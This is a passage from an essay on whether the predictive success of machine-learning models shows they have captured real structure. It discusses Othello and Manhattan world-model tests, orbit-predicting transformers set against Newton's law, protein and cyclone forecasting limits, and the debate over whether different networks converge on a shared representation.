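so p is 25%. Out of 200 systems, 50 have the structure and 45 of those succeed, while 15 of the other 150 succeed without it. A successful system then has a 45 in 60 chance, or 75%, of having the right structure.

Now suppose that 25% of the systems without the structure succeed. If the other figures stay the same, p falls to about 8%, and a successful system has only a 23% chance of having the structure. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often models succeed without the structure, which people can investigate by experiment.

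Whether predictive success shows that a model has captured real structure also depends on what "structure" means. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, so it succeeds when it gets the shapes right. If representing structure means no more than this, then saying that AlphaFold represents structure adds little to saying that it predicts well. Rowbottom's team conclude something stronger, that AlphaFold represents the relations between amino acids that determine the shape. They claim only that their argument is as good as the traditional one, not that it is sound. Someone who finds their conclusion absurd could take that as a reason to reject both arguments.

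*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), which uses the weather model GraphCast as its example, defends the weaker conclusion that successful systems contain quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were also about something. This avoids the objection that nothing inside a network has a meaning until a person gives it one. But it doesn't make it any less likely that a model could predict successfully without having captured the right structure.

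AlphaFold's competition results are good evidence of its accuracy on proteins like those in the competition, but most of its other predictions have not been tested directly. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova 2024) points out that scientists mostly take the predictions at face value and use them in further work, such as drug discovery, where experiments come much later.

### Naked prediction

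Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, question whether science needs to conclude that a successful model has captured real structure. They describe the outputs of machine learning as "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists. An astronomer who predicts a planet's position from Newton's theory relies on claims about masses and forces, while one who uses a network needs only the data and the instruments. If naked predictions are enough for science, it can do without theories about unobservable things, which by default favours anti-realism.

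Hooker and Hooker ask what theories add to prediction. A theory of gravity, for example, applies to other solar systems and shows which motions are possible as well as which will happen. But a defender of naked prediction can reply that people only use the resulting predictions in practice. Systems that change abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another, where a tiny difference can have a large effect, may be an exception, but Hooker and Hooker don't consider it decisive. They defend realism mainly because knowing what the world consists of is valuable in itself.

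They also imagine that Newton never found his law but had a network trained on astronomical data. If he compared its internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably find numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. He couldn't work out the law of gravity from them, but a Martian might be comfortable using them.

A network could give naked predictions, with no theory to explain them, and still have captured gravity in a form no person can read. Such predictions cast doubt on the need for theories, but they leave open whether predictive success is evidence that a model has captured real structure.

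Simplifying a network doesn't settle the question either. Votsis's *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate* discusses pruning, in which researchers remove most of a network's parameters and retrain the rest. The result can be less than 10–20% of the original size and just as accurate. A realist can say that the original contained a kernel of truth along with needless complexity, while an anti-realist can say that accuracy is a poor sign of truth, because the original was very accurate even though most of it was unnecessary.

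A better test is to look for situations in which a model that has captured the structure would behave differently from one that has only fitted the data. For example, a network trained on orbits should be able to adapt to predicting forces if it has captured gravity, but may fail if it has only fitted past orbits.

### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how a model can predict well without capturing any structure. In their example, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that can each hold 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a test with a series of moves long enough to fill a column would reveal that the program doesn't track the board.

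The team then trained transformers on directions for trips between intersections in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves, such as "north, east, east". Some transformers learned from shortest routes and one from random routes.

The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal. When the network trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

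A traveller can often reach the same corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. The streets leading away from the corner are the same either way, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes after both. The network trained on shortest routes did this for only 10% of the places tested, and the one trained on random routes did it for 50%.

The team also drew the map that the second network's directions implied, adding false streets only when the real ones couldn't account for a direction. The map included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

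They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if drivers had met detours. The table shows how often the whole trip was still valid. The last two rows are for a similar test with the board game Othello.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
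| Othello championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Computer-generated Othello games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The network trained on shortest routes is strong evidence against the second step of the argument from success. Someone who knew only its scores on ordinary trips would have wrongly inferred that it had a map.

The case of the random routes is less clear. The test for reaching the same corner is strict, because a network fails if even one of 30 sampled routes is acceptable after one approach and not the other. A network that can recover when half of its turns are replaced must have captured a good deal of the street plan, even if it also implies some impossible streets. (This network was also larger and had far more training data.)

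### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so a player has to know the whole board to tell which moves are legal. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of a board, and it learned to predict legal moves.

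According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Li's team could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. Their probes were non-linear, however, and might have computed the board state themselves. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were enough if each square was labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Changing the activations along the directions these probes found affected the predicted moves in the same way.

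These experiments support the argument from success much better than an accuracy score could. The network predicts legal moves partly because it keeps track of the board, and researchers can change its predictions by changing that record. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the experiments as evidence that the network has an internal model of something outside itself, rather than superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow others.

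Later tests show that whether a network that predicts well has learned the rules depends on its training data. In 2024, Vafa's team tested two of Li's networks, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. Different openings can lead to the same board, after which the same continuations are legal. The first network treated such openings alike 98% of the time, but the second almost never did. Earlier tests had shown little difference between the two. Championship players probably reach only a small share of the positions the rules allow, so a network can predict their moves without learning the rules for the rest.

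Another test is whether a network uses the board position when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict Othello moves and then gave them small new tasks. Each task assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible position, and the network had to learn the assignment from a few examples. A network that represents games by their positions should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position.

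The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer given the same tasks scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Learning Othello made networks of four other designs better at treating identical boards alike, but they too got worse at telling different boards apart.

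When the team trained one network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network seems to have kept as much of the board as it needed to predict moves.

These results are compatible with Li's, because a network can use the board to predict legal moves without using it for every other task. The argument from success is therefore much stronger for structure that the original task requires than for structure that would be useful elsewhere.

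### Orbits without Newton

The same 2025 study included a test close to the case that Hooker and Hooker had imagined. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like this law.

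They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on examples of the forces and searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the force's strength. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

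F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could not be expected to infer the masses from a list of positions. But distance can be worked out from positions, and a network that had learned about gravity should at least have used distance.

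### A partial reversal

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had presented the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer began with an unrelated code for each bin. It had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, it had learned this so imperfectly that a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps.

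Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They varied how many earlier positions a network could use, and used linear probes to test for quantities from Newton's and Kepler's theories. The table shows the share of the variation in each quantity that the probes recovered.

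| Positions available | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

A general-purpose network can therefore contain accurate information about gravitational forces, contrary to what one might have concluded from the earlier study. But the researchers had to steer it there. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short. Three successive positions also give the acceleration:

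acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt²

If a planet's x-coordinates are 1.00, 1.10 and 1.18 at time intervals of 0.2, its acceleration in that direction is about −0.02/0.2², or −0.5. A network that can use only two positions must compute something equivalent to this acceleration to predict the third. Liu and colleagues limited their network to two positions, so their result came partly from that restriction.

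The networks that could use more positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between these networks by accuracy would have chosen Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. This counts against the argument from success if "the relevant structure" means the underlying law. But the orbits really are ellipses, so the more accurate networks had captured something true about them. The result is therefore consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that success indicates some real regularity.

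Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often contain adequate internal models that track real regularities, but that they usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because they do little to unify different phenomena.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Probes alone can't show that the networks used the forces, and the researchers did not repeat the earlier study's test of training the network on new tasks.

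### Proteins and storms

In these examples, people already knew the rules of the game, the street map or the law of gravity. Scientists use learned models where they know less, but some cases still allow a similar test.

Newer systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether four such systems had learned the physics of binding. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the amino acids that hold ATP in place. Replacing all of these with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed most of the contacts that attract ATP, but the systems still put ATP in its usual position. When the team filled the site with bulky amino acids instead, the predictions still tended towards it, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

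The systems seem to have relied on the protein's resemblance to proteins in their training data. This is evidence that they can predict real complexes accurately without representing the forces that hold the complexes together. It is weaker evidence about whether they can identify molecules that won't bind, because the systems have to place the ligand somewhere and were trained mostly on molecules that do bind.

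Also in 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a weather network, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the 1979–2015 training data, then tested the network on category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023. It was about as accurate for global weather as a network trained on all the data, but it could not forecast these cyclones accurately.

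Other versions were trained on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. They showed some skill at forecasting category 5 cyclones there, so the network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins. But it could not infer how strong storms behave from weak ones, whereas a conventional weather model applies the same physical equations to both.

These results limit both the first and second steps of the argument. Accuracy on ordinary weather is a success, but strong cyclones are so rare that a network can fail to predict them with little effect on its average score. The experiment shows that accurate global forecasts are not enough to rule out the same failure in GraphCast, though it doesn't show that GraphCast would fail this way.

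### Whether networks converge on one picture

A different defence of the argument starts from agreement between networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that more capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design and training data, or one uses images and another text. If they do, the world itself might be the best explanation for their agreement.

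Huh's main measure is how far two networks agree on an item's nearest neighbours, meaning the items each network represents as most similar to it. Suppose an image network represents a photograph of a cat as most similar to photographs of a dog and a fox, while a language model represents its caption as most similar to the captions for the dog and a lion. The networks share one of two neighbours, so the overlap is 50%. The score for the two networks is the average overlap across many photographs. Huh's team found higher scores among more capable models.

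Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the items, including how far apart distant ones are. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can score higher on these measures for reasons unrelated to the world. Wider networks look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Going from 12 layers to 48 in each network raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher even if the networks' representations haven't converged.

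To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that a cat in one network was paired with, say, a bridge in the other, and measured how similar the networks still looked. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity mostly disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not necessarily on the whole arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbour measure.

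Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way Gröger's team corrected the best match over layers can itself remove the trend. They conclude that the question of whether the whole arrangement converges remains open.

Even if models do converge, the cause could be something other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Random networks have learned nothing from data, so their similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The study attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and shared patterns in language.

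Shared design is a less convincing explanation for agreement between an image network and a language model, because their inputs are so different. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the two may agree because they learned from the same human choices about what to notice and describe. Shared errors in the training data can also produce agreement, as they would in two navigation networks trained on maps missing the same street.

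*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore separates a modest reading of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, from the stronger claim that they converge on a single underlying reality. Agreement between networks doesn't by itself support the stronger claim, because it doesn't determine what their shared states represent. The article suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would examine how models use their representations in a task, as the Othello researchers did when they changed a network's internal representation of the board and found that its moves changed.
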